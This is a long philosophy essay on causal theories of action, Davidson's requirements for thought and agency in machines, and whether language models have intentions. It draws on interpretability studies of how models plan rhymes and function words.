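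Christopher Peacocke, John Bishop and Michael Smith looked for the difference in how closely the movement depends on what the agent has in mind. Suppose the climber had wanted to let the rope out slowly, or to let go with his left hand only. If he was acting deliberately, his hands would have done that instead, but if he was unnerved, they would have opened the same way regardless.

This explains what is wrong in the climber's case better than the proximate-cause condition does. His nerves matter because the movement they cause doesn't vary with what he plans to do. The relevant variation is with his plan rather than the strength of his desire, since a climber who wants more strongly to be rid of the other man might tremble more.

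Peacocke raised a harder case in *Holistic Explanation* (1979). A neurophysiologist reads a patient's intentions from his brain and decides to stimulate his nerves so that his body moves exactly as he intends. Every detail of each movement depends on the patient's intention, but Peacocke thought that the patient was not acting. If an automatic device did the same, it would be more like an artificial nerve, and most people would say that the patient moved his own arm. Peacocke therefore required that the causal chain from intention to movement not run through another person's intentions. This seems right, but it explains what it is for one person to act on his intention partly by referring to the intentions of others, which weakens the hope of explaining agency in simpler terms.

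Conditions about what would have happened also have a familiar weakness. Imagine that the climber deliberately lets go while a doctor stands by, ready to open the climber's hand with an electric current if the climber changes his mind. The hand would have opened whatever the climber had planned, yet the doctor did nothing and the climber let go. A defender of the sensitivity condition can reply that we should consider only the ability the climber actually used and ignore the doctor. That reply is reasonable, but it relies on the idea of an agent's *using* an ability, which is close to what we were trying to explain.

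### Guidance

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that causal theorists were wrong to focus on what came before a movement. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* quotes his alternative, which is to consider whether the movements "as they occur are under the person's guidance".

Frankfurt called behavior purposive when it adjusts to offset things that would otherwise interfere with it. As Carter explains, being purposive isn't enough to make behavior an action. Your pupils widen purposively when the light fades, but you don't guide them. In Frankfurt's best-known example, a driver's car coasts downhill through gravity alone. He is satisfied with its speed and direction and may never touch the controls, but he still guides its movement because he is ready to step in if he needs to. So an agent can guide a movement without causing it.

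The climber can't slow or stop his hand as it opens, so he isn't guiding it. Frankfurt's account therefore gives the right answer, that the movement isn't his action, without our having to look into his history. The account also works for a variation in which the rope starts to slip because the climber is nervous, and he notices that he could tighten his grip but is content to let the rope go. He is now in a position like the driver's, and it is natural to say that he let the other man fall.

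Frankfurt has to explain what makes one kind of guidance the person's own, because something in the body also adjusts the pupils to the light, much as a driver adjusts his car to the road. An obvious answer is that the driver would correct the car's course because of what he wants and believes. But that brings mental states back as causes, at least in the corrections he is ready to make. If we reject this answer, "the person guides it" seems to mean little more than "it is the person's action".

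According to *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021), more recent versions of Frankfurt's guidance theory try to cover passive, automatic and habitual actions without treating psychological states as causes. The paper finds these versions problematic and recommends another of Frankfurt's claims, that actions and mere movements differ in themselves. It argues that Anscombe's approach takes this difference more seriously.

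Davidson needn't accept that actions differ in themselves from other bodily movements. He points out that two burns can look exactly alike although only one is a sunburn, because the sun caused only one of them. That difference is real, and a movement could likewise be an action because of what caused it. He should add that the causes must keep working until the movement is finished, which would let him keep the most convincing part of Frankfurt's account.

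### A story with nobody in it

Some critics think the causal theory would leave out the agent even if it fully solved the problem of deviant causal chains. J. David Velleman objected in "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992) that in the usual account, reasons cause an intention and the intention causes a movement, while the person is only the place where these events happen.

In Velleman's example, a man meets an old friend to settle a small disagreement. The friend's offhand remarks provoke him, he raises his voice, and they part in anger. Later he realizes that his grievances had produced a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution had made his words sharp. His desires caused a decision and the decision caused his words, without any freak event like a stampede of pigs in between. But he may well feel that his resentment was speaking, rather than he himself.

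Velleman wanted to explain the agent's role in action without Chisholm's agent causation. He proposed that the desire to act in accordance with reasons fills that role. This desire adds its force to whichever motives seem to offer the best reasons, and a person can't disown it while still weighing what to do.

The example is persuasive about what it is to stand fully behind one's action, but less clearly relevant to the problem in "Agency". The angry man did speak to his friend, and he knew he was speaking. Davidson wanted to distinguish cases like this from cases where somebody jiggles your hand. Hornsby reads Velleman as accepting that the causal theory is adequate for agency short of the highest kind.

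Hornsby herself doesn't accept this. In *Agency and Alienation* (2004), she rejects Velleman's search for an agent "amid the workings of the mind" and proposes looking instead at the agent's place in the world. Her objection in "Agency and Actions" begins with a version of the causal theory on which actions are bodily movements that a desire and a belief both cause and justify. If "movement" means what a foot does when it moves, the theory is about something that isn't anybody's doing, and in this story, she writes, "no-one ever does anything".

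Hornsby thinks that adding better mental states can't solve this problem. Michael Bratman suggested that when people govern themselves fully, their actions come from policies about which of their desires to treat as reasons. Hornsby doubts that ordinary people have many such policies. A considerate person doesn't seem to need a policy of treating other people's feelings as reasons. Her power to govern herself also isn't present only when the right mental state is active, since most of what she does in a day is unremarkable.

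Hornsby holds that an agent causes what her actions bring about. A driver who slams on the brakes causes the car to stop, but she doesn't cause her slamming on the brakes, because that is her action. On this view, Taylor confused acting with what one makes happen by acting. The first half of Davidson's dilemma doesn't apply to Hornsby's view, because she doesn't think an earlier causing leads up to the action.

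Davidson could accept much of this. He too denied that people normally cause their own actions. He had no objection to calling an agent a cause, but he thought we understand this only when we can restate it in terms of events. Hornsby denies that we can always restate it that way. She thinks we can't tell which events are a person's actions unless we already know what the person caused.

A Davidsonian might reply that we explain how someone digests her lunch by describing muscles and enzymes, and nobody complains that this leaves out the person who ate it. An explanation by her desires and beliefs, he could say, need not leave her out either. Hornsby could answer that digestion goes on in people without their doing it, so the comparison supports her objection. The Davidsonian then has to say how action differs from digestion, and his answer must be that the person's own reasons cause an action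 in the right way. But the climber's want and belief were also his own, so the answer depends entirely on "in the right way", the phrase Davidson despaired of explaining.

### Actions as causings

Alvarez and Hyman also hold that agents cause the effects of their actions, but they draw the more radical conclusion that actions are not events. On their view, to act is to exercise a power to make something happen, and an action is an agent's *causing* of an event.

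The Finnish philosopher G. H. von Wright distinguished an action's *result* from its *consequences*. The result is the event that the agent causes in performing the action, and the consequences are the effects of that event. The result of a killing is a death, and the killing's consequences might include a funeral. The killer causes the death but not the killing, which avoids the regress that threatens Taylor's account.

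It follows, on their account, that two actions are the same if and only if they have the same result. If Jessica opens a trap by pulling a lever, she performs two actions, because the lever's motion and the trap's opening are different events. But if Mary makes Fred blush, and Fred is the Secretary of State, then making Fred blush and making the Secretary of State blush are the same action, because there is only one blush. They would therefore say that Davidson's queen performed more than one action, even though she had nothing left to do after moving her hand. Similarly, a white billiard ball's hitting a red one may be all it takes for the red one to move, but the collision and the red ball's movement are still two events.

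Their main argument that actions aren't events is about raising an arm:

1. If my raising my arm is an event, it is either my arm's rising or an event that causes my arm to rise.
2. It isn't my arm's rising, because to raise my arm is to cause it to rise, and causing something is not the same as the thing caused.
3. It isn't an event that causes my arm to rise, because that would be hidden in my nervous system, and people can see me raise my arm.
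4. So my raising my arm is not an event.

Davidson rejected the second premise. In a later essay he wrote that my raising my arm and my arm's rising can be the same event. Alvarez and Hyman object that he had also distinguished tripping oneself from the tripping this causes. Davidson could reply that in tripping myself I make one movement that leads to another, but when I simply raise my arm, there is no earlier movement of mine. A component theorist could reject the first premise and say that the raising is a larger event that includes both the nerve signals and the rising. Alvarez and Hyman point out that such an event would be partly invisible. This objection is weak, because we can see something without seeing all its parts, as when we see a tree but not its roots.

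Alvarez and Hyman also have to explain ordinary sentences about actions. Davidson's analysis of these sentences requires events, but they think the events may be the results of actions. This works for "Jessica opened the trap at noon", because the trap's opening happened at noon. It works less well for "Jessica opened the trap with her left hand", which seems to describe what she did rather than how the trap moved.

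Alvarez and Hyman have a better case on causation. They point out that there can still be room for agents even if other events and states cause every event that has a cause, contrary to what Velleman had assumed. An event in my nerves may cause my arm to rise, and I may cause it to rise too. The nerve signals help to explain how I am able to raise my arm, just as chemistry explains how an acid is able to corrode metal. Davidson had complained that agent causation involves no law, but this kind comes with all the laws of physiology. It also avoids much of the mystery in Chisholm's account, because it is an ordinary kind of causation that acids have too.

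### Acids, hearts and people

Alvarez and Hyman accept that acids are agents. Taylor had argued that agents move themselves while lifeless things are only acted upon, and that it is never "up to" an acid whether it dissolves a lump of zinc. Alvarez and Hyman reply that this shows only that the acid can't choose. It still has the power to dissolve zinc, and it acts when it does so. If a man drops the zinc into the acid, both are agents, but only the man can act for a reason. Lifeless things seem less passive if we think of volcanoes or the sun rather than sticks and stones.

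Chemists sensibly use the word "agent" this way. Davidson could accept that use and say he was asking a narrower question. If acids act, then so do hearts, and we still need to know why a woman acts when she wiggles her ears but only her heart acts when it beats.

Alvarez and Hyman give part of an answer. They think that when I simply raise my arm, parts of my body cause the brain events that make it rise, and I don't. Suppose I raise my arm in an experiment because I want those events to occur. I ensure that they have occurred, but it doesn't follow that I caused them. Alvarez and Hyman admit that the boundary between what I do and what my parts do is probably vague, and that they can't tell which side muscle contractions fall on.

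Hyman later drew the boundary by requiring a person's motor and cognitive systems to work together. Bianchi finds this requirement useful because it separates two contrasts that philosophers often run together. When acid burns my skin, something happens *to* me, whereas when my bone marrow makes blood cells, something happens *in* me without being done to me. Hyman's definition of action as causing a change excludes the burn, and the systems requirement is meant to exclude the making of blood cells.

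Some evidence could help Hyman answer Bianchi's counterexample of mental arithmetic. People who imagine speaking slightly tense their speech muscles, and people with Parkinson's disease are slow even at imagining movements. But as Bianchi replies, these studies are mostly about thoughts of bodily movement, and they don't show that we need the motor system to think about justice. Hyman's requirement is also too broad. When a snake frightens someone, both systems are active as her body gets ready to run, but becoming frightened isn't something she does.

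Bianchi proposes that a human being acts when the executive system coordinates the other systems to produce what happens. Psychologists use this term for a group of processes that keep information in mind, suppress distractions, and apply the right abilities to a task. When you search a tree for a robin, these processes keep the image of a robin active, direct your eyes and screen out noise. The proposal counts walking, talking and mental arithmetic as actions, but not heartbeats or knee jerks. It also seems to exclude the climber, since fright loosened his grip without any such coordination. The case of someone who drums her fingers without noticing is less clear, because it depends on how much the executive system contributes to such movements.

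This proposal may seem to bring intention back under another name. Bianchi answers that many executive processes are unconscious, and that even if every human action came from an intention, it wouldn't follow that the intention is what makes it the person's action. But maintaining a goal and suppressing whatever would interfere with it is much of what intentions are supposed to do. A Davidsonian can therefore accept the proposal as a description of how reasons cause actions "in the right way" in human beings, but would deny that it defines action, since something built quite differently might also act for reasons. Bianchi's proposal allows for this, because it covers only agents that have an executive system or something with the same function. If an anarchist commune with no leaders can act, its actions need a different explanation.

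## What Davidson required of a machine that thinks and acts

Davidson held that an action must be intentional under some description, so a machine can act only if it can intend something. He thought a machine could, in principle. In "Representation and Interpretation" (1990), collected in his *Problems of Rationality* (2004), he reasoned that a person is a physical object that works according to physical laws, so nothing in principle stops people from building an object just like a person. Such an object could think, intend and act, and it wouldn't have to be made of flesh. He wrote that if he learned that the philosopher Daniel Dennett was made of silicon chips, he wouldn't change his mind about Dennett's intentions or "be greatly surprised."

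Davidson set demanding conditions for having intentions. In 2001 he wrote that we have good reason to suppose that no other animal on earth thinks, "and certainly" no machine.

### One desire requires many others

Davidson thought that computers play chess only in a metaphorical sense. Moving a piece as part of a game is an intentional action, so the player must want to win, or at least understand what winning is. That understanding requires a general idea of winning that applies beyond chess, along with the ideas of a rule and of an activity that people pursue for its own sake. Ordinary desires also compete with one another and grow stale if they are repeatedly frustrated. A machine whose only aim is checkmate lacks these ideas and has no desires that behave this way, so in his view it doesn't really want to win.

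He said the same about beliefs. A computer may tell us that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30. It doesn't know this, because it doesn't know what a flight is, where Turin is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. Its makers could add these facts, and Davidson saw no reason in principle why they couldn't keep adding more until the computer knew what it was talking about. Until then, we can't interpret the computer as believing anything about flights, even though it represents the timetable.

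Davidson held that beliefs and desires come only in large, connected sets, a view called holism. Someone can't have a belief about trees without many other beliefs, for example that trees grow, need water and can burn. He denied that there was a fixed list of these further beliefs and never said how many would be enough.

Many of the connections are logical. If we are sure that a woman believes Honolulu is west of Tahiti, and we take her to say that Tahiti is west of Honolulu, we are probably misinterpreting her. To attribute beliefs to her at all, we have to find her largely consistent, and largely right about her surroundings, by our own standards. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. Davidson thought that a creature we could not find largely rational would have no beliefs. People can still be irrational, but only if most of their beliefs make sense.

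### An artificial man

In "The Material Mind" (1973), Davidson asked whether we could find out what a machine thinks by studying how it is built. He imagined scientists who understand the brain completely and build a man, called Art, from a few dollars' worth of water and other common materials. Art is physically just like a human. He answers questions, or seems to, and jumps if you prick him with a pin. His makers can explain all his movements in terms of physics.

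Davidson thought the makers would learn much less about Art's mind from all this than we might expect. They copied a human body without using any laws that connect states of the brain with beliefs. He accepted that each of Art's thoughts is also an event in Art's brain, so the makers could match any finite list of thoughts with physical events one by one. But they would have no general rule for picking out, in physical terms, everyone who believes that Beethoven died in Vienna.

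Even if the makers discovered exactly which sights and sounds dispose Art to say "That's a whale," they still wouldn't know what he means. If he learned that the animal wasn't a mammal, his response would depend on what he means by "mammal." If the whale looked tiny, his response might depend on whether he thought he was looking through the wrong end of a telescope. No single part of his brain corresponds to his understanding of "whale," because each response depends on further beliefs. The makers have to interpret the whole pattern of what he says and does. Davidson concluded that to find out whether Art has a mind, we must stop thinking of him as a machine and judge him as we would a man.

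Art's insides still matter. If we found a radio receiver in him and learned that somebody was steering him by remote control, we would no longer be tempted to credit him with thoughts. Davidson also expected brain research to make an enormous difference to the study of perception and memory. Art's makers could work out what he would do in any fully specified situation, which would give them all the evidence about his behavior that an interpreter could want, but they would still have to interpret it.

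### Why conversation isn't enough

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. In "Turing's Test" (1990), Davidson simplified the test so that the interrogator questions a single object and decides whether it is thinking.

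When a machine's replies are in good English and make sense, that can hardly be an accident. Davidson agreed that thought must be responsible for them, but it may be the programmer's thought. Someone who understands English could write a program that connects words only with other words. The machine's sentences would then have the meaning the programmer gave them, but the machine wouldn't mean anything by them.

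Davidson objected that Turing's test doesn't let the interrogator see enough of the machine's outward behavior, whereas people often object that Turing considered only outward behavior. We find out what a speaker means by "dog" by seeing how the use of the word depends on dogs. So we must be able to see what the machine is responding to, and it needs a body that can respond to many of the things we respond to.

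Even this isn't enough. A machine with a camera and a suitable program might say "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in range. We assume that a person who does this learned the word from dogs, but the machine may never have encountered one. Davidson adapted an argument from the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, about a man who learned the word "dog" from "cogs", animals that look exactly like dogs but aren't. When this man first meets a dog and calls it a "dog", he is mistaken, because his word applies to cogs. He is disposed to use the word just as we are, but he means something different by it because of his past.

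Davidson concluded that thought and meaning require a history of dealing with the world, and that a machine without one means nothing. In his example, a man's history decides which of two things he means, but it doesn't follow that someone with no history would mean nothing at all.

### Language and other people

Davidson also thought that only creatures with language can have beliefs. In "Rational Animals" (1982), he discussed the American philosopher Norman Malcolm's example of a dog chasing a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and runs up a maple, but the dog doesn't see this and barks up at the oak. Malcolm said that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson asked whether the dog also thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, which is the same oak. These are different beliefs, and it's hard to see what could show that the dog has one and not the other.

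He admitted that this falls short of showing that thought requires language. His main argument had two steps:

1. To have any beliefs, a creature must have the concept of belief.
2. To have the concept of belief, it must have language.

He supported the first step by considering surprise. Suppose I believe there is a coin in my pocket but find the pocket empty. To be surprised, and not just startled, I have to realize that what I believed was false. Davidson held that nobody could have beliefs without being able to be surprised in this way. So anyone with beliefs must understand that believing something doesn't make it true.

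For the second step, he argued that people who talk to each other must think of themselves as sharing a world that either of them may be wrong about. Language is therefore enough to give them the idea of objective truth. He admitted he didn't know how to show that it was the *only* way to get that idea, and offered an analogy instead. A person bolted to the ground could see which direction an object was in but not how far away it was. To work out the distance, they would need a second point of view, and he thought another speaker provides one.

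In later essays Davidson used this idea, which he called triangulation, to explain what our words and thoughts are about. A child learns to say "table" when there is a table in front of her. The table causes her to say it, but so do the light reaching her eyes and the signals in her nerves. Davidson argued that the word means tables rather than patterns of light because her teacher is responding to the table too, and the table is where the causes of their two responses meet. A difference between two people's responses also gives some sense to the idea that one of them is wrong. For example, two people might usually react alike to lions, but one of them reacts to a half-hidden lion as if it were a gazelle.

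Davidson regarded triangulation as necessary for thought but not sufficient. Some monkeys make different warning sounds for snakes, eagles and lions, and the monkeys that hear them respond suitably to each, but he denied that these monkeys have beliefs.

The claim about surprise is the weakest part of the argument. When the dog finds no cat in the oak, it may start sniffing around the other trees. It seems to have given up a false belief without thinking about beliefs. Davidson would reply that only its behavior has changed, but that reply assumes what he was trying to show.

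### Swampman

Davidson's best-known example of the importance of history comes from "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987). He imagines that lightning destroys his body as he stands near a dead tree in a swamp, and that by pure coincidence the tree turns into an exact physical copy of him. Nobody can tell the copy, Swampman, from Davidson. Swampman leaves the swamp, seems to greet Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write articles on radical interpretation (Davidson's name for working out from scratch what a speaker means and believes).

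Davidson held that Swampman recognizes nobody, means nothing by the sounds he makes, and has no thoughts. In a footnote, he wrote that Swampman only needs time to acquire the right history. Swampman's strange origin is not the obstacle, since Davidson allowed that an object created by accident or by design could think.

But if Swampman has no thoughts, he has no intentions, and by the test in "Agency" he performs no actions. When he opens the front door of Davidson's house, the movement of his arm is no more an action than a spasm is. This is hard to believe, since his hand finds the handle and he would presumably try another door if this one were locked. It is also hard to reconcile with "The Material Mind". Art had no past either on the day his makers finished him, yet Davidson wrote that, leaving aside how Art was made, our grounds for calling him a voluntary agent would be as good as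 they are for any human being.

The philosophers Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig pointed out a tension between Swampman and Davidson's own account of radical interpretation. *Swampman, response-dependence, and meaning* argues that the problem goes deeper than they realized, because Davidson relied on two incompatible accounts of meaning. That view is understandable, since Swampman means something as soon as he starts talking if meaning is whatever a good interpreter could work out by watching a speaker among the things he talks about, but not if meaning depends on how the speaker learned his words.

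*Why swampman would not even get as far as thinking it was* rejects the example itself, arguing that the thought experiment doesn't follow through on its own assumption that Swampman comes into existence suddenly and in a different place from Davidson. Even without the example, we can still ask whether thought requires a past. Davidson is clearly right that memory does, since nobody can remember a lunch he never ate. It is much less clear that Swampman would need a past to want to get out of the swamp.

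### Keeping the account of action without the theory of thought

Davidson needed both his account of action and his theory of thought to exclude Swampman and the dog:

1. Whatever acts does something that is intentional under some description.
2. Whatever acts intentionally has beliefs and desires that cause what it does.
3. Whatever has beliefs and desires has a language and a history of dealing with the world and with other speakers.
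4. So whatever acts has a language and such a history.

The first two premises come from "Agency" and "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", and the third comes from Davidson's theory of thought. Neither his argument that the queen's killing the king was her moving her hand nor his claim that reasons are causes depends on the third premise. Someone could accept both and still hold that a belief is any inner state that guides behavior in the right way. On that view, cats, Swampman, and some machines might act. They could even keep some holism, since a creature might have many connected beliefs without being able to put any of them into words.

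Infants give us a reason to do this, since a baby who reaches for a spoon seems to be doing something months before she can talk. Davidson's account of how children learn words also makes more sense if they can already act, because the child who learns "table" tries out sounds and looks where her teacher looks. Davidson acknowledged that we have no good vocabulary for what lies between having no thought and having it. In "Turing's Test", he wrote that it makes most sense to treat thoughtfulness as a matter of degree, as it surely is in a developing child. If so, agency should come in degrees too, and the baby may already have some.

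In reply to the objection about animals, Davidson said that an explanation can be useful without being true. Someone who knows no better might explain the path of a heat-seeking missile by saying that it wants to destroy an airplane. But there is a better explanation, because the desire belonged to the people who designed the missile. This reply works well for missiles but less well for cats, because, as Davidson conceded, we often have no better way to explain what an animal does than by its beliefs and desires.

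### Applying the theory to language models

In Davidson's account, the programmer gives a machine's words their meaning. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* makes a similar claim about language models. It argues that what a model writes can be true or false, but only derivatively, and explains this by the intentions behind the model's design. The comparison isn't exact, because nobody writes a language model's connections between words by hand. The model learns them from text that enormous numbers of people wrote. Davidson could still say that the thought behind the model's sentences belongs to those people.

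Some philosophers see a kind of holism in how language models work. A model represents words as points in a space with many dimensions, and a word's meaning seems to depend on which other words are near it. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a defense of this idea against Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, who objected that holism makes meanings unstable, since if a word's meaning depends on all its connections, any change in them seems to change the meaning. Davidson would accept at most half of this picture, because he thought a sentence's meaning depends on its causal relations to the world as well as its relations to other sentences, and nearness to other words provides only the latter.

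His theory also counts against the philosopher Beatrice Fazi's more ambitious claim that these models build coherent, self-enclosed "worlds" of their own. *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* objects to this claim partly on the basis of Davidson's argument that we can't make sense of conceptual schemes radically different from ours. We would have to be able to translate at least some of what such a system wrote to have reason to think it was saying anything, but if we could translate it, we would have no reason to credit the system with a separate scheme.

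Koťátko (2025), in *Struktura, intence a automatismy řeči*, instead questions Davidson's assumption that intentions lie behind everything people say. Koťátko tries to describe what language models do in conversation, including verbal tricks, without mentioning beliefs or intentions, and then asks whether some human talk could be described the same way. Much of our conversation may be habit, in which we say whatever would naturally come next. But habit isn't always enough. Koťátko imagines a Czech and a German who share a prison cell in São Paulo and have to plan something together with only a few words in common, so they must choose each word for what they think the other will understand. This is very close to the situation Davidson took as his model of communication. If Koťátko is right about ordinary talk, though, fluent sentences are weak evidence of an intention even in people.

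Researchers also disagree about what evidence to use when attributing beliefs to these systems. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts Davidson, whose interpreter may use only behavior, with the American philosopher David Lewis, whose interpreter starts from all the physical facts. Lewis's version suits researchers who study the mechanisms inside a model. The title of *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, however, states that such research can't do without behavior. Davidson was less strict than the contrast with Lewis suggests. He also wanted to know a machine's history, and he would have stopped crediting Art with thoughts if he had found a radio receiver inside Art. For Davidson, then, what we find inside a machine can give us reason to reject an interpretation of its behavior, but we can't use it to work out what the machine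 believes unless we also interpret what the machine does.

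## Whether language models have intentions that cause their outputs

A language model scores every possible next token, a word or piece of a word, based on the text so far. A program then picks one of the higher-scoring tokens, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Suppose a model answers a question about trains this way. On Davidson's account, the answer is the model's action only if the model had a reason for giving it, such as a desire to help and a belief that this answer would help. That reason must also have caused the answer in the right way, and the model must know what it is doing under some description.

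Philosophers disagree mainly about whether models have reasons at all. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes of this kind to deeper disagreements about language and cognition. Researchers have altered models' inner states to see which ones affect the output, and their results bear on the other conditions.

### Interpreters, inner states and borrowed goals

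Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them explains its behavior well. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) cite Davidson and show how this view could solve a puzzle about language models. They first defend a rival view, which they call bibliotechnism. On that view, a model is like a photocopier or a printing press, and even its new sentences inherit their meaning from what people have already written.

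Bibliotechnism has trouble with new names for new things. Suppose a model writes a long program, calls one part of it "the hopper", and later warns that the hopper has a fault. Nobody had used the name for that part before, so the name could not have inherited its reference from earlier use. If the model intended the name to stand for that part, that would explain the reference. A defender of bibliotechnism could instead attribute the intention to the model's makers, its user or its readers. But the makers and the user may never have thought about that part of the program, and the warning seems to have been about that part before anyone read the warning.

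List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, develops Dennett's version of interpretationism. Dennett counted anything as an intentional system if we can usefully predict much of its behavior by attributing beliefs and desires to it. List worries that this makes agency depend on the observer, and asks instead whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an agent. For free will, he also requires that the system's beliefs and desires make a difference to what it does. He doesn't try to settle whether any current system qualifies, but he points out that people consist of cells that are mindless mechanisms, so the simplicity of a computer's steps can't rule out agency.

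Critics say interpretationism makes minds too easy to have. But it needn't attribute desires to Davidson's heat-seeking missile, because we have a better explanation of the missile's path. We may not have a better explanation of a language model's behavior. If a model is haggling over the price of a car, nobody can work out its next offer by inspecting its billions of parameters, but we can predict a lot by assuming it wants to pay less. This is a good reason to describe the model as wanting to pay less, though Davidson would still ask whether that desire caused the offer.

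Representationalists look for inner states that play the right role. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether models have internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act. They argue that models meet key conditions of several theories of representation, but find the evidence about action inconclusive. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams describes some of the evidence for beliefs. A model's internal patterns of activity differ between sentences it treats as true and sentences it treats as false. If researchers shift the model's pattern for "Paris is the capital of France" towards the patterns for sentences it treats as false, it starts to respond as if Paris were not the capital. A state like this carries information and affects what the model writes. *Interpretability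 Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* objects that such methods are too fragile to identify beliefs or intentions.

Sceptics hold that the apparent goals belong to somebody else. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots". *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) sets out the sceptics' argument that models learn only to predict sequences of words, have no access to the intentions of the people who wrote them, and so produce language without intending anything. Sceptics can accept that the output looks purposeful. To continue a begging letter well, a model has to predict what somebody who wants money would write, but it is the imagined writer who wants the money. Similarly, when a chatbot is helpful, the goal may belong to the company that trained it or the user who asked for help.

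*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that even if a model's words are about the world because its inner states map onto things outside it, it doesn't follow that the model uses the mapping intentionally. The review finds no strong evidence that models have the intentionality people attribute to them. *Meaning without reference in large language models* answers the sceptics by distinguishing two senses of "intention". In the first, speakers intend what they say if their words come from an inner representation of the meaning, and a language model does convert inner states into words. In the second, speakers must be planning towards a goal, and experiments can look for such planning.

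People get many of their desires from parents, employers and advertisements, so the fact that a model's goal came from elsewhere doesn't show that the model lacks it. A stronger sceptical argument compares the model with an actor. An actor playing Hamlet wants to perform the part but doesn't want to kill a king. We can then ask whether a model has anything like the actor's desire to perform.

The British philosopher Keith Frankish gives an answer of this kind. He finds it implausible that models have communicative desires, such as wanting you to know when your train leaves, but also implausible to deny that they do. He proposes that a model is playing what he calls the chat game, in which a good move is the kind of reply a person might give, and that the model wants only to make good moves. This fits Davidson's account, since the model's reply could be intentional under the description "making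 a good move" but not under "informing the passenger". But the same desire fits every reply, so it explains very little about why the model gave this one.

### Williams's five marks

Williams asks how closely a model's inner states resemble intentions. He draws five marks of intention from the philosophical literature, relying heavily on Bratman's work on planning, and applies them to two kinds of state that other researchers had found.

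Eric Todd and colleagues showed models pairs of words such as "rich, poor" and "young, old", followed by a single word such as "up". Models usually continue with "down". The researchers found a pattern of activity that represents the task of giving an opposite, which they called a function vector. When they inserted it while a model was reading only the word "common", the model wrote "rare". Williams's other candidates are "output features", patterns of activity that push a model towards a particular word or kind of response.

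| Mark | What it means in people | What Williams found in models |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | A belief should fit the world, while an intention should change the world to fit it | Some evidence, because both kinds of state push the model towards an output |
| Distality | We can intend to snap our fingers now or to retire in thirty years | Fairly strong, though it is unclear how far ahead the states reach |
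| Abstraction | An intention to get a well-paid job leaves the details open | Fairly strong, since "give the opposite" covers many different words |
| Commitment | An intention settles what to do and resists reconsideration | Weakest, because rival options stay active together |
| Planning | An intention leads us to choose means and rules out conflicting plans | Fairly strong for output features |

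These verdicts need qualifying, first because some philosophers think a state has a directive function only if it exists because it directs behavior, as hearts exist because they pump blood. Function vectors may not meet this condition, since a model may have acquired them by predicting other people's text, and their power to direct its own writing may be a side effect. Second, the same state might only describe the text while the model is reading a prompt, and direct the model's behavior only once it starts to write.

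Commitment is a problem because a model writing a couplet may have states for "rabbit", "habit" and "grab it" active at once, all influencing the line. Chance then plays a part in choosing between them, so in ten runs the model might end the line with "rabbit" seven times. Williams describes this as biasing the outcome without committing to it, and he suspects that the design of these models makes the problem hard to avoid. In the abstract of his paper, on PhilPeople, he calls the overall result "mixed". In another abstract on the same page, for a paper on whether AI systems can be artists, he and five colleagues are more positive. They report evidence that some models may have all three kinds of intention that philosophers have required for authorship.

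Williams's marks bear on whether a model has anything like a reason or an intention. The lack of commitment matters less on Davidson's 1963 view, which explained intentional action by desires and beliefs, without a separate state of intending. It matters more on his 1978 view that an intention is an unconditional judgment in favor of doing something, because three rhymes that each have some influence don't amount to such a judgment.

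### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Researchers at Anthropic gave its model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have written the second line word by word and found a rhyme only at the end, or it might have chosen "rabbit" beforehand and written the line to end with it.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, summarizes the evidence that the model chose the last word of the line beforehand. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features at the line break and added one for "green", the line's ending changed, but doing the same at other points had no effect. In a test on 25 poems, adding the feature for a planned word made the model end the line with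 that word 70% of the time. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied, so either their tools missed some or the model doesn't always plan.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give a stricter definition of planning. A model plans for a word only if an inner representation of the word does two things:

1. It causes the model to write the word later, which they call forward planning.
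2. It causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it, which they call backward planning.

Researchers' ability to predict the later word from the model's inner state doesn't show that the model planned it. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, they could probably predict many of its later outputs, but the model doesn't need a plan to produce them. The requirement of backward planning resembles Davidson's idea that an agent does one thing as a means to another.

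Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, ranging in size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models phrases such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" should first write "an". The largest model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Switching off the features for the planned word made the correct "an" less likely, and strengthening them fivefold helped models that had failed. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports a similar effect in all 23 models it covers, where steering a model towards a different answer changed whether it wrote "a" or "an" before the answer.

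Couplets require planning much further ahead. The larger models Hanna and Ameisen studied rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme early, but showed little sign of shaping the rest of the line to lead up to it.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether models have such a state and whether it causes their output, using models of more than ten sizes from three families. A simple program they trained could predict the coming rhyme from a model's internal state at the line break, and this became easier as models got larger. They then replaced that state with one from another poem. Only one model, Gemma-3-27B, depended on the state for its rhyme. The others kept relying on the last word of the previous line. In those models, the state at the line break, like Larry's desire for a cream soda, fitted what happened but didn't cause it.

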